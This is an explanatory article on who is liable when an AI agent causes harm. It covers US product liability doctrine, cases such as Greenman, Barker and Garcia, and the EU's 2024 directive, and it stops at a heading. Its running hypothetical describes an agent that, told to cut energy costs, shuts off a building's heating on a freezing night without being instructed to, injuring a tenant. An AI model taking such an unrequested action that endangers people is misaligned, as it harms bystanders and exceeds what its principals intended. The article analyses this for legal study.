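# Design defect or user misuse: who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

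## What does it mean to blame the design or the use of an AI agent?

Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a product pay for harm caused by a defect in it. The law developed through disputes over food, drugs, cars and machine tools, and AI agents now raise the same kind of dispute. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as sending messages, running code or controlling equipment. When an agent injures someone or destroys their property, the company that built it and the customer who used it can disagree over whether its design or its use was to blame. American courts settle such disputes mostly under rules that judges developed state by state. In the European Union, a new directive governs products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

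### The agent and the people around it

An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on agents and the law of civil wrongs, gives the example of someone who asks a model to draft an email and still chooses whether to send it. In the paper's contrasting example, an agent asked to book the cheapest flight may search the airlines, compare the prices, enter the card details and complete the purchase without anyone looking at the steps in between.

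IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government authority, distinguishes two settings that determine how much damage an agent can do. The first is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. The second is its autonomy, or how freely it can choose its route to a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. An agent that can only read a boiler's temperature is fairly harmless however freely it plans, but its autonomy starts to matter if it can also switch the boiler off.

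Four parties stand around the agent, and they control different things.

The developer builds the model or agent and supplies it to others. It chooses the training data and method, sets the default safeguards, decides which ones customers can switch off, and writes the manual. Several firms often share this work, with one supplying the model and others the platform or tools. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that these choices usually make the developer best able to prevent harm, and that the developer can also spread the cost of prevention through its prices.

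The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent into use. It chooses the task, connects the tools, grants permissions and arranges supervision. IMDA advises deployers to give an agent only the tools its task needs and to require human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions. It also advises them to check on the reviewers, because one who almost never overrules the agent may have stopped reading the requests.

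The user instructs the agent and mainly controls the wording of the request. The user may be the deployer or one of its employees or customers.

AI agents can also harm outsiders. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the examples of a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car and a patient whose doctor relies on an agent's faulty reading of a scan. Neither chose the system, and they may not have known it was there. Herbosch thinks the case for making developers and deployers pay is stronger here, since leaving the loss with people who could not have avoided it does nothing to prevent future accidents.

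Control is less neatly divided than the list suggests, because the deployer sets the permissions from options that the developer chose. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which by default needs approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Customers can relax those defaults for low-risk projects, because people who face too many approval requests stop paying attention to them. A deployer that loosens a safeguard may therefore be using a feature that the developer included for good reasons. It may also know very little about the safeguard, since an outside supplier's agent is hard to observe from inside the deployer's organisation.

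### The heating case

In an invented case, a developer sells a general-purpose agent that asks for confirmation before it takes a risky action. The manual warns customers against turning the confirmations off. A landlord turns them off, connects the agent to the boilers of an apartment building and tells it to cut energy costs. On a freezing night the agent shuts off the heating. A tenant is injured, and the loss comes to 100,000 euros.

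The landlord here is both deployer and user, and the tenant is the outsider. The landlord chose the task, the connection to the boilers and the lack of supervision. The developer had earlier decided how to train the agent to weigh a stated goal against the safety of people nearby, which actions count as risky, and whether a customer could turn off the confirmations. The agent turned the heating off as a way to lower bills, though nobody had told it to.

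A court would want to know several facts the story leaves out: whether one switch disabled every confirmation or the landlord could have kept the ones that protect people, whether the manual mentioned injury or only "unexpected results", and whether the agent had access to a weather forecast.

Turning off confirmations is fairly common. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users gave it more freedom. Programmers' mistakes are often easy to undo, so the figure is weak evidence about people who use agents to run boilers. Still, it makes it hard for a developer to say that the landlord's choice was a surprise.

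### Negligence and strict liability

The tenant can sue on two main grounds, and they require proof of different things.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, and it is the default rule for accidents. The tenant would have to show that the landlord or the developer behaved less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. One classic way to decide what counts as reasonable is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

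$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose leaving the agent in sole charge of the boilers carries a 1 in 500 chance each winter of an injury costing 100,000 euros. The expected loss is 200 euros a winter. If a separate thermostat that keeps the flats above 15 degrees costs 50 euros a winter and removes the risk, a landlord who doesn't install one is negligent.

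Under strict product liability, the tenant need not prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Herbosch explains that negligence leaves the victim with the loss from any accident that happens despite the developer's due care, while strict liability puts that loss on the developer. The developer therefore has a reason to keep looking for cheap ways to prevent such accidents.

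Strict liability for a product applies only if the product is defective, and only to businesses that sell or distribute products. A torts textbook on the platform Open Casebook uses cars as an example: ordinary negligence law covers most people, while a stricter standard applies to those in the business of selling cars. Because the landlord doesn't sell agents, a claim against the landlord would ordinarily be for negligence, while the developer may face claims in both negligence and strict liability.

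### From a lathe to the Restatements

The modern American rule dates from an accident in a home workshop. In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. Two years later, he was using it to turn a block of wood when the block flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the set screws were inadequate, so normal vibration let the part holding the wood move away from it, and that better fastenings existed. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which appealed, arguing in part that Greenman had waited more than ten months to give the notice that sales law required.

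The Supreme Court of California upheld the award. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, Justice Traynor (1963) held that the notice rule was made for dealings between merchants and did not apply to an injured consumer's claim against a distant manufacturer. The manufacturer was liable even without a contract or promise, because it had put a defective article on the market knowing that buyers would not inspect it for defects. Traynor wrote that the purpose was to place the cost of such injuries on manufacturers rather than on injured people who are "powerless to protect themselves". A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, Ford objected that its car had passed through other dealers and that the last of them had removed the power steering unit before the sale. The court answered that strict liability covers defects whatever their source.

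The rule then spread through a Restatement, a systematic summary of judge-made law written as numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and scholars founded in 1923, publishes the Restatements. The Institute describes them as addressed mainly to courts, and as stating the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it (American Law Institute, 2025). They do not bind anyone until a court adopts them, but they are influential. Courts in every American jurisdiction routinely cite them, as *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) points out.

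Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from the mid-1960s, generalized the California rule. Under it, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user or consumer is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care and never dealt with the victim. The rule applies only if the product reached the user without substantial change. The great majority of states adopted the section. CALI's free casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints its text.

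Section 402A did not explain what made a product defective. That was the main purpose of the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which divides defects into three kinds and "supersedes" section 402A, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* page. Courts have widely adopted the three categories, but the definition of a design defect drew heavy criticism. The two scholars who drafted the Restatement later had second thoughts about the categories, as the law review site Jotwell has noted.

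### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a bad bolt in one truck out of thousands. CALI illustrates this with *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007). The owner of a nearly new pickup claimed that its rear axle had come loose and caused his crash, and Ford replied that the crash had knocked the axle loose. The Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict for the owner and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that they must find a deviation from Ford's specifications, which the accident alone did not prove.

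A design defect is a danger built into every copy of a product. A CALI exercise for students uses the example of a coffee brewer whose unusually wide spout was chosen for flavour but makes spills somewhat more likely. Each brewer is made as the company intended, so a buyer who burns their hands has to challenge the design. Under the 1998 Restatement, the buyer must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative.

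A product has a warning defect when its instructions or warnings are missing or inadequate. For example, a bathroom cleaner that gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach is defective if it is sold without a warning about bleach, even if it is otherwise a good cleaner.

Only the first kind carries fully strict liability, since a maker is liable for a bad bolt however careful its factory was. The definitions of the other two depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. Copies of a program are normally identical, so an agent's equivalent of a bad bolt would be something like a corrupted installation or a broken temperature sensor. Most harmful behaviour comes from training, and Herbosch expects courts to treat it as a matter of design. Herbosch would prefer them to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that developers are strictly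 liable for it. That would help victims, but it fits poorly with *Ledesma*, because poor data affect every copy alike and do not depart from the plan unless the developer can be shown to have missed its own specification.

The tenant in the heating case would therefore probably argue that the design was defective, because a safer agent would not have let one setting remove all protection, and that the warning was inadequate, because the manual did not make the danger plain.

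### Both, or neither

A defect is a property of the product, and misuse is something a person does with it, so finding one does not rule out the other. For example, a driver who speeds in a car with weak brakes is misusing a defective car.

In the heating case, both the landlord and the developer could easily be at fault. The landlord ignored a warning, handed the boilers over to the agent and left nobody watching them in winter. The developer may have built a switch that turned off every confirmation, when it could have kept the ones for life-threatening actions. Yao objects to the habit of making either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system bear the whole loss, and points out that the law has long had ways to divide a loss among several parties. Yao proposes that a user who knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode should take on more of the blame,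 but that the design is still defective if the agent treats that one choice as permission for acts with serious consequences for others. The proposal binds no court and does not settle how large each share should be. It also needs care when the victim is an outsider. The landlord's informed choice may count against the landlord, but the tenant made no such choice and accepted no risk.

Misuse is harder to define for an agent than for a lathe. Greenman won by showing that he had used the Shopsmith as its maker intended, and everyone knew what a lathe was for. A general-purpose agent has no short list of intended uses. Cutting energy costs is an ordinary thing to ask of one, and the off switch came with the product, but the developer can reply that the manual set the limits of proper use. Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision,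 so this landlord's responsibility would depend heavily on how much the landlord understood about what the agent might do to a boiler.

There may also be no one to blame. Products that work exactly as they should can still hurt people, as Open Casebook observes of car crashes. Suppose instead that the developer's design was as safe as anyone could reasonably make it, and that the landlord had tested the agent for months, fitted a backup thermostat and asked a caretaker to check the flats, but the thermostat failed on the one night the caretaker was ill. Herbosch stresses that an AI system will inevitably make errors if people use it often enough, and that the last gains in accuracy can cost more than they are worth. If the agent was not defective and nobody was careless, the tenant bears the 100,000 euro loss unless insurance or another rule, such as a landlord's duties under the lease, covers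 it.

On the original facts, the landlord looks careless, but that does not clear the developer. However, the tenant's strict liability claim against the developer depends on whether the thing that caused the harm was a product, an issue Greenman never had to argue.

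## Is an AI agent a product, and which of its harms are covered?

An AI agent usually runs on its developer's computers and reaches the customer through a subscription, so the developer can argue that it sells a service rather than a product. If a court agrees, strict liability does not apply and the tests for defects matter much less. Those tests also don't help someone whose kind of loss product liability excludes. Product liability clearly covers the kind of loss an injured tenant suffers, but not the losses of many other people whom an agent could harm.

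### What American courts have treated as a product

Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Services don't count. The drafters didn't decide whether software is a product, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), an order on claims against social media companies. They noted only that academics had long wanted to include it, and that sales law treats mass-marketed programs as goods and a program written for one customer as a service. Under that distinction, an agent that thousands of landlords subscribe to is more likely to count as a product than one that a consultancy built for a single apartment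 block.

Of the older cases the order reviews, developers like *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) best. Mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after a reference book led them to eat a dangerous species. They sued the publisher, and a federal appeals court ruled against them. The judges held that the book's paper and print could be a product but the ideas in it could not, so product liability law did not cover errors in the text. They remarked in passing that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result its makers designed it for. Other courts have treated maps and navigational charts as products, because an error in a chart is unambiguous and a ship's captain relies on it directly to steer.

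*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) applied similar reasoning to an algorithm. New Jersey's courts used a statistical model to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The model played a part in the release of a man who then killed the claimant's son. The appeals court held that the model was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and because it supplied "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations". The first reason doesn't help a developer that sells its agent. The second might help a developer whose agent only makes suggestions, but the agent controlled the boilers without human review, whereas in New Jersey a judge made the decision to release. The opinion also isn't binding precedent.

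Claimants prefer *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and the claimants argued that the filter and the app's rewards together encouraged dangerous driving. The appeals court let their negligent-design claim proceed because it concerned how Snap had built the app, not anyone's messages. But the judges assumed that the app was a product, so the case is weak support for arguing that software is one.

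A Florida trial court did decide this question in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who blamed the company's app for distracting drivers by making them check it constantly. The court held that the app was a product because Lyft had designed and distributed it and the claim arose from its design. Although it is only one trial court's decision, this case is the closest of these to the heating case, because software contributed to a physical accident and the victim was a third party.

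### Judging software feature by feature

The 2023 order concerned hundreds of claims that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had harmed children by addicting them. The companies argued that their platforms were services, and the families that they were products. The court rejected both positions as too crude. It was not persuaded by the fact that the companies hired "product managers", or by the families' point that the apps buzz and vibrate, which it attributed to the phones.

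Instead, the court examined each feature the families complained about. The First Amendment or Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, had already barred claims over some of them. For each of the nine remaining alleged defects, the court looked for a physical counterpart and considered whether the defect concerned how the app worked or the material people saw on it. Parental controls resembled child-proof locks on medicine bottles, and limits on screen time resembled timers and alarms. The court allowed claims over all nine to proceed, although it thought the failure to label edited photos was a closer call. But the claims under Ohio law all failed because Ohio's statute covers only tangible things.

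This method would probably help the tenant. A confirmation before a risky action resembles many physical safety features, such as a machine press switch that needs both hands. The complaint that the landlord could turn off every confirmation at once does not concern ideas or expression. It is harder to predict how a court would treat the complaint that the developer trained the agent to weigh costs too heavily against people's safety. That tendency is spread throughout the model, so nobody can point to it as they could to a missing button. The tenant's lawyers might compare it to a badly calibrated thermostat.

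It may also matter whether the agent comes built into the boiler. The order cites a Michigan case in which a court treated the software that ran an assembly line as part of the line. Even in Ohio, an agent built into a boiler's controller would be easier to treat as part of a product than the landlord's agent, which is a separate subscription that the landlord connected later.

### The Los Angeles verdict

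In October 2023, however, a California state judge ruled that social media platforms "are not 'products' for purposes of product liability claims", but allowed negligence claims, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. The first of these cases to reach a verdict was brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child.

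On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both Meta and YouTube, but this was not a product liability verdict. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors answered yes to whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether it failed to warn adequately of a danger that users would not realize. They answered yes to the same questions about YouTube on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Neither form included a question about whether the service was a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for extending product liability to the features of such services, but acknowledges that this court was unwilling to do so.

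ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. In June the judge refused to order a new trial and held that Section 230 did not bar the claims, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, so the verdict isn't final. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict against either defendant. Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and a few days later Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap, the remaining defendant, had settled too.

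The first trial shows that a claimant like the tenant can challenge the design of software without establishing that it is a product, but must then prove that the developer was careless. Having to prove carelessness may add little difficulty in a suit against the developer, because the American definition of a design defect is already close to negligence. It adds more in a suit against a company that merely resold the agent, because strict liability can apply to a seller that was not careless.

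### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The fullest American ruling on whether an AI system is a product concerns Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and was addicted within months. He talked mostly to bots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*, and came to feel he was in love with one. He withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and did worse at school. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with that bot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

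The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) asked for an early dismissal. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue, including a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. When ruling on an early dismissal, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and considers only whether they could support a claim.

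The defendants first argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the bots write. The court agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It reasoned that speech must express something, and drew on Justice Barrett's question in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when people leave a decision to a language model. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the court was plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech by definition and the only real question is who is speaking. His argument is stronger than the court's for chatbots, but it wouldn't help the developer in the heating case much, since an agent that closes a valve hasn't written anything to anyone.

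The defendants also argued that the app was a service. The court separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not verify users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its bots human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in it, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

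Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the defects in an app without discussing what it does, so the two groups can't be separated. He would keep everything intangible out of product liability. His objection is strong in *Garcia*, where a bot's stammers and "uhms" are both design choices and words on a screen. It is weaker for an agent that operates equipment, because the tenant's complaint would make sense even if the agent had never produced a sentence.

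The ruling carries limited weight. The court refused to let the defendants appeal early, as McWaters and Stubblefield report, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, so no jury weighed the evidence and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Lawyers also disagree about what the court decided. McWaters and Stubblefield write that it accepted Character A.I. as a product, while the Mondaq article treats the question as unresolved. In October 2026, OpenAI told another Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

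### Software under the European directive

In the EU, Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines "product" to include software. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, are more specific. Recital 13 of the adopted version, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), names AI systems and covers software whether the customer installs it on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. The landlord's agent is therefore a product, and its developer could not avoid that classification by calling it a subscription.

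Whether the directive applies depends on when the product reached the EU market, not on when the accident happened. An agent that first reached the market in November 2026 starts out under the 1985 directive, even if it shuts off a boiler two years later. It was unclear what counted as a "product" under the 1985 directive, which is one reason the EU replaced it.

Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of media files and e-books, or bare source code. It doesn't cover services as such either, but a digital service counts as a component if a product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service. One example in recital 17 is a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. If the maker of a smart boiler supplied an online agent to run it, the agent could likewise count as a component of the boiler.

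Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, software loses the exemption if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses them for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the free part, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. So if the landlord had downloaded an agent that hobbyists gave away, the tenant would have no developer to sue under the directive. The recital describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, so it is arguable whether the exemption covers a model whose developer publishes little more than the trained weights.

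### Where bad advice falls

Suppose the agent only tells the landlord that the flats will stay warm enough overnight without heating, and the landlord believes it and turns the heating off by hand. The developer now has a much better defence, even though the flaw in the agent's training and the tenant's injury could be the same as before.

In America that defence starts with *Winter*. The landlord read something false and acted on it, as the mushroom enthusiasts did, and *Garcia* also keeps ideas and expressions out of product liability. The tenant would reply that the agent is more like a navigational chart, because it gives a specific answer about a specific building and people adopt such answers without much thought. The question matters in cases like that of a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says made him delay treatment until he had a pulmonary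 embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

The directive can be read as either excluding or covering harm caused by an agent's advice. On a narrow reading, the advice is information, and someone harmed by following it is in the same position as the reader of a bad e-book. On a broader reading, recital 13 only prevents claims that the text itself is a defective product. The program that generated the text is still software, which, according to the recital, can cause damage "through its execution". The broader reading seems more natural. The recital's examples of information are files with fixed content, whereas an agent composes its advice afresh and may do so badly because of how its developer trained it. However, the broader reading would make developers strictly liable for a vast amount of ordinary conversation, so a court may hesitate to adopt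 it.

Either way, much could depend on whether the landlord let the agent act or only asked for its opinion, which the tenant knew nothing about. Many agents will give opinions and act in the same job. An agent might misread the forecast, assure the caretaker that the flats are fine and then close the valve, and each side's lawyers would focus on the step that helped their case.

### Which losses count

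Article 6 of the directive limits a manufacturer's liability for a defective product to a closed list of losses. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Only human beings can be victims under the directive, so a company has no claim of its own. Recital 24 confirms that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

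American law reaches a partly similar result through the economic loss rule. The 1998 Restatement makes sellers liable for "harm to persons or property", and a claimant who has lost only money must usually rely on a contract instead. Harm to the product itself counts as a financial loss. If Greenman's Shopsmith had fallen apart without hurting him, he could have complained only that he hadn't got what he paid for. A victim can recover wages lost because of an injury, since that loss follows from physical harm. The usual justification for the rule is that buyers and sellers can deal with disappointing products through prices and warranties, and that without some limit a single faulty program could make its developer liable to everyone whose business it slowed down. The details and exceptions vary by state.

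The table applies both sets of rules to six things an agent might do, assuming the agent is a product and a defect caused the loss.

| What the agent does | EU directive | American product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Injures a tenant | Covered | Covered |
| Deletes a family's photos | Covered, unless someone also used them for work | Uncertain: a court must first accept that data are property |
| Deletes a company's database | Not covered | Uncertain, and often left to the contract |
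| Makes a purchase that nobody authorised | Not covered | Not covered |
| Leaks personal data | Not covered by itself | Generally not covered |
| Publishes a false accusation | Not covered by itself | Not covered |

The family's claim for the lost photos is weaker than the table suggests. If the family has a backup or can download the pictures again for free, there may be no material loss to compensate. If the pictures are gone for good, most of their value is sentimental, and whether the family can be compensated for that depends on the law of the member state. An American family would face a similar difficulty even if the judge accepted that data are property, because old holiday pictures have almost no market value.

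EU product liability rules treat work use differently for property and for data. A freelancer's laptop is covered as long as she uses it partly in her private life, but her files are not covered if she uses them even partly for work. If a defective agent wrecked the laptop, the agent's developer could therefore be liable for the machine but not for the half-finished projects on it, which may well be worth more.

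The two systems also treat business property differently. Suppose the pipes in the heating case freeze and burst. Under the directive, the tenant can claim for ruined furniture. A landlord that is a company can claim nothing, and neither can a private landlord who uses the building exclusively for business. American law has no such exclusion. The building is property other than the agent, so the landlord could ordinarily bring a claim, although its own part in the accident would count against it.

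Other laws cover some of the harms that the directive does not. A person whose data is leaked may have a claim under data protection law, which the directive does not change, and someone whom an agent falsely accuses of a crime can sue for defamation. If the leak or accusation causes a recognised psychiatric illness, a European victim could also try to claim under the directive for personal injury.

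The deleted database may be the most important gap in the directive's coverage. If agents are so far thriving mainly in software development, as The Decoder reported, the losses they cause will often be to company data and not to people. A company that loses data depends largely on its contract with the developer, which the developer will usually have written. Article 15 of the directive prevents a developer from using contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person, but it doesn't apply to losses outside the directive.

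A third party who loses only money may have no contract to claim under. Suppose the landlord's AI agent cancels the building's internet connection to cut costs, and a tenant who works from home loses a week's income. The directive excludes this loss, and in America the economic loss rule normally would too. The tenant has no contract with the developer, so unless the lease promised a working connection, the tenant may have nobody to claim from.

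## How do American courts decide that a design is defective?

Even if an American court accepts that the landlord's agent is a product, the tenant must prove that its design was defective, and the states disagree about what that means. Courts in some states compare the product with what an ordinary buyer would expect, others weigh its dangers against the cost of avoiding them, and several let a claimant try both. The choice of test matters for agents because ordinary people have few settled expectations to apply under the first, and reliable accident figures for the second are scarce.

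### What an ordinary consumer would expect

The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. Under comment i to that section, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with ordinary knowledge would expect. Most of the comment's examples are things people eat, drink or smoke. Under the comment, good whiskey isn't defective just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil is.

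The consumer expectations test is convenient for claimants because they may not need the maker's files. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, explains that the company that designed the product often has the evidence needed for a negligence claim, whereas claimants can more easily show what consumers expect.

The consumer expectations test works badly for claimants when a danger is well known. Most people have heard that AI systems make mistakes, so on a strict reading of comment i, developers would have to do less to avoid liability as the reputation of agents got worse. The comment also refers to the product's buyer, who in the heating case is the landlord. An ordinary landlord who had turned off the confirmations might expect some bad decisions about the heating, but probably not one that left people freezing.

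### *Barker* and the burden of proof

In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a very large forklift, on a building site in Santa Cruz. He had driven it only a few times. He was lifting lumber towards a second storey from ground that sloped in several directions when other workers thought they saw the load tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him.

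Barker's expert said the loader needed outriggers, arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. The manufacturer replied that Barker had misused the loader on ground too steep for it, and that an experienced operator would have known the loader was no substitute for a crane. The jury sided with the manufacturer by ten votes to two.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed that verdict because the trial judge had told jurors to consider whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court held that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways. The claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then loses unless it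 proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. In weighing benefits against dangers, jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

Meeting ordinary expectations is therefore a minimum in California, and a product that meets them can still be defective. The judges cited a case in which a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see the hole. A developer in the state can't defend its agent by arguing that nobody trusts agents.

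The judges moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer because, they reasoned, the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that it knows best. They also allowed jurors to use hindsight, so a manufacturer that took reasonable precautions can still be liable if its design turns out to be too dangerous for users or bystanders. This is the main difference from negligence, and it helps the tenant, who is a bystander.

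The burden of proof could decide a case about an agent. The developer is likely to know far more than the tenant about how often customers turn confirmations off, what its own tests found and what a safer version would cost. If neither side can produce a convincing accident rate, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under the risk-benefit half of *Barker*, the developer has that burden. In a state such as Texas, the claimant must prove that a better design existed, so the tenant may well lose.

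### When expectations run out

*Barker* left it unclear when jurors could rely on expectations alone. The Supreme Court of California answered that question in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). In 1984 a skidding Datsun hit Terri Soule's Camaro near one of the Camaro's front wheels. She claimed that the wheel then broke loose, collapsed backwards and smashed the floor into her feet, while General Motors blamed the force of the collision. The trial judge let the jurors use either of *Barker*'s tests, and they awarded her $1.65 million.

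The appeal judges held that the trial judge should have instructed the jurors only on risks and benefits, because drivers don't know how a wheel bracket ought to behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed. Jurors may rely on expectations only when users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below a commonly accepted minimum of safety, as when a car explodes while waiting at a stoplight. The manufacturer then can't answer with experts who say that the design was worth its risks. Soule kept her award anyway, because the lawyers had fought the trial almost entirely over expert evidence and the mistaken instruction had probably made no difference.

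A claimant who chooses the wrong test can lose the case, as happened in the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Model X with two doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and drove the car into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button, and Harcourt hadn't known about an optional feature that required a PIN to drive.

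Harcourt relied only on consumer expectations at trial. The appeal judges accepted that people may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car, but held that this was not enough to prove a defect. Product injuries are nearly always unexpected, so if surprise were sufficient, nearly every product that injured someone would be defective. The judges doubted that consumers share any minimum expectations about how a car should guard against toddlers, especially a car with so many unusual safety features. The trial judge had said Harcourt "may be right" about the defect, but Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test and had no other claim left.

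The result seems harsh, since few expectations about cars are more widely shared than the one Harcourt relied on. The tenant's case could fail in the same way, because it also involves an unfamiliar product, an optional safeguard and an unusual chain of events. The tenant could reply that everyone knows what a heating system is for, and that one that leaves people to freeze is more like the exploding car. A jury might agree, but the tenant's lawyers would be rash to rely on that argument alone.

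### A reasonable alternative design

Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement replaced the consumer-expectations test for designs with a risk-utility test. To meet it, a claimant must usually propose a reasonable alternative design. Proof that engineers could have built the alternative is not enough. In their model jury instructions, New Jersey Courts treat whether the alternative was reasonable in the circumstances as a separate issue.

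A claimant must normally describe a safer version of the product, even when the complaint is that nobody should sell the product at all. According to the Restatement's commentary, courts have generally left it to legislatures and agencies to decide whether companies may sell dangerous products that are already in wide use, such as alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools. A tenant who argued that no AI agent should control a boiler, without saying what a safer agent would have done, would therefore probably fail.

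Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They maintain that it was already the majority position in American courts and that consumer expectations can't work as a test on their own. Clune objects that the rule brings back the burdens of a negligence claim, which strict liability was meant to remove, and would keep the consumer expectations test available everywhere. In a case about an AI agent, the claimant can often find a safer design by looking at a rival product's settings, but the cost of adopting that design is much harder to discover from outside.

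Clune's survey of the fifty states and Washington, D.C. found little consensus. Seven states, including Nevada and Oklahoma, use the classic consumer-expectations test. Sixteen jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, weigh risks against benefits and require proof of an alternative design. Five states let claimants use either test or both. One of them is Pennsylvania, whose courts declined to adopt the 1998 Restatement but took account of some of its principles. Arizona, Colorado and Florida follow *Soule*. Most of the others combine the tests in their own ways. In five of these states, for example, jurors hear about consumer expectations, but the claimant must also prove an alternative design.

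The same accident can therefore be tried differently in different states. When a car's roof collapses in a rollover, Nevada lets jurors decide, with help from experts, whether the roof met consumers' expectations, while a California court has refused to let jurors apply that test. The difference is smaller in practice. Clune cites a survey that found claimants in states with a pure consumer-expectations test almost always presented an alternative design anyway.

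### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm

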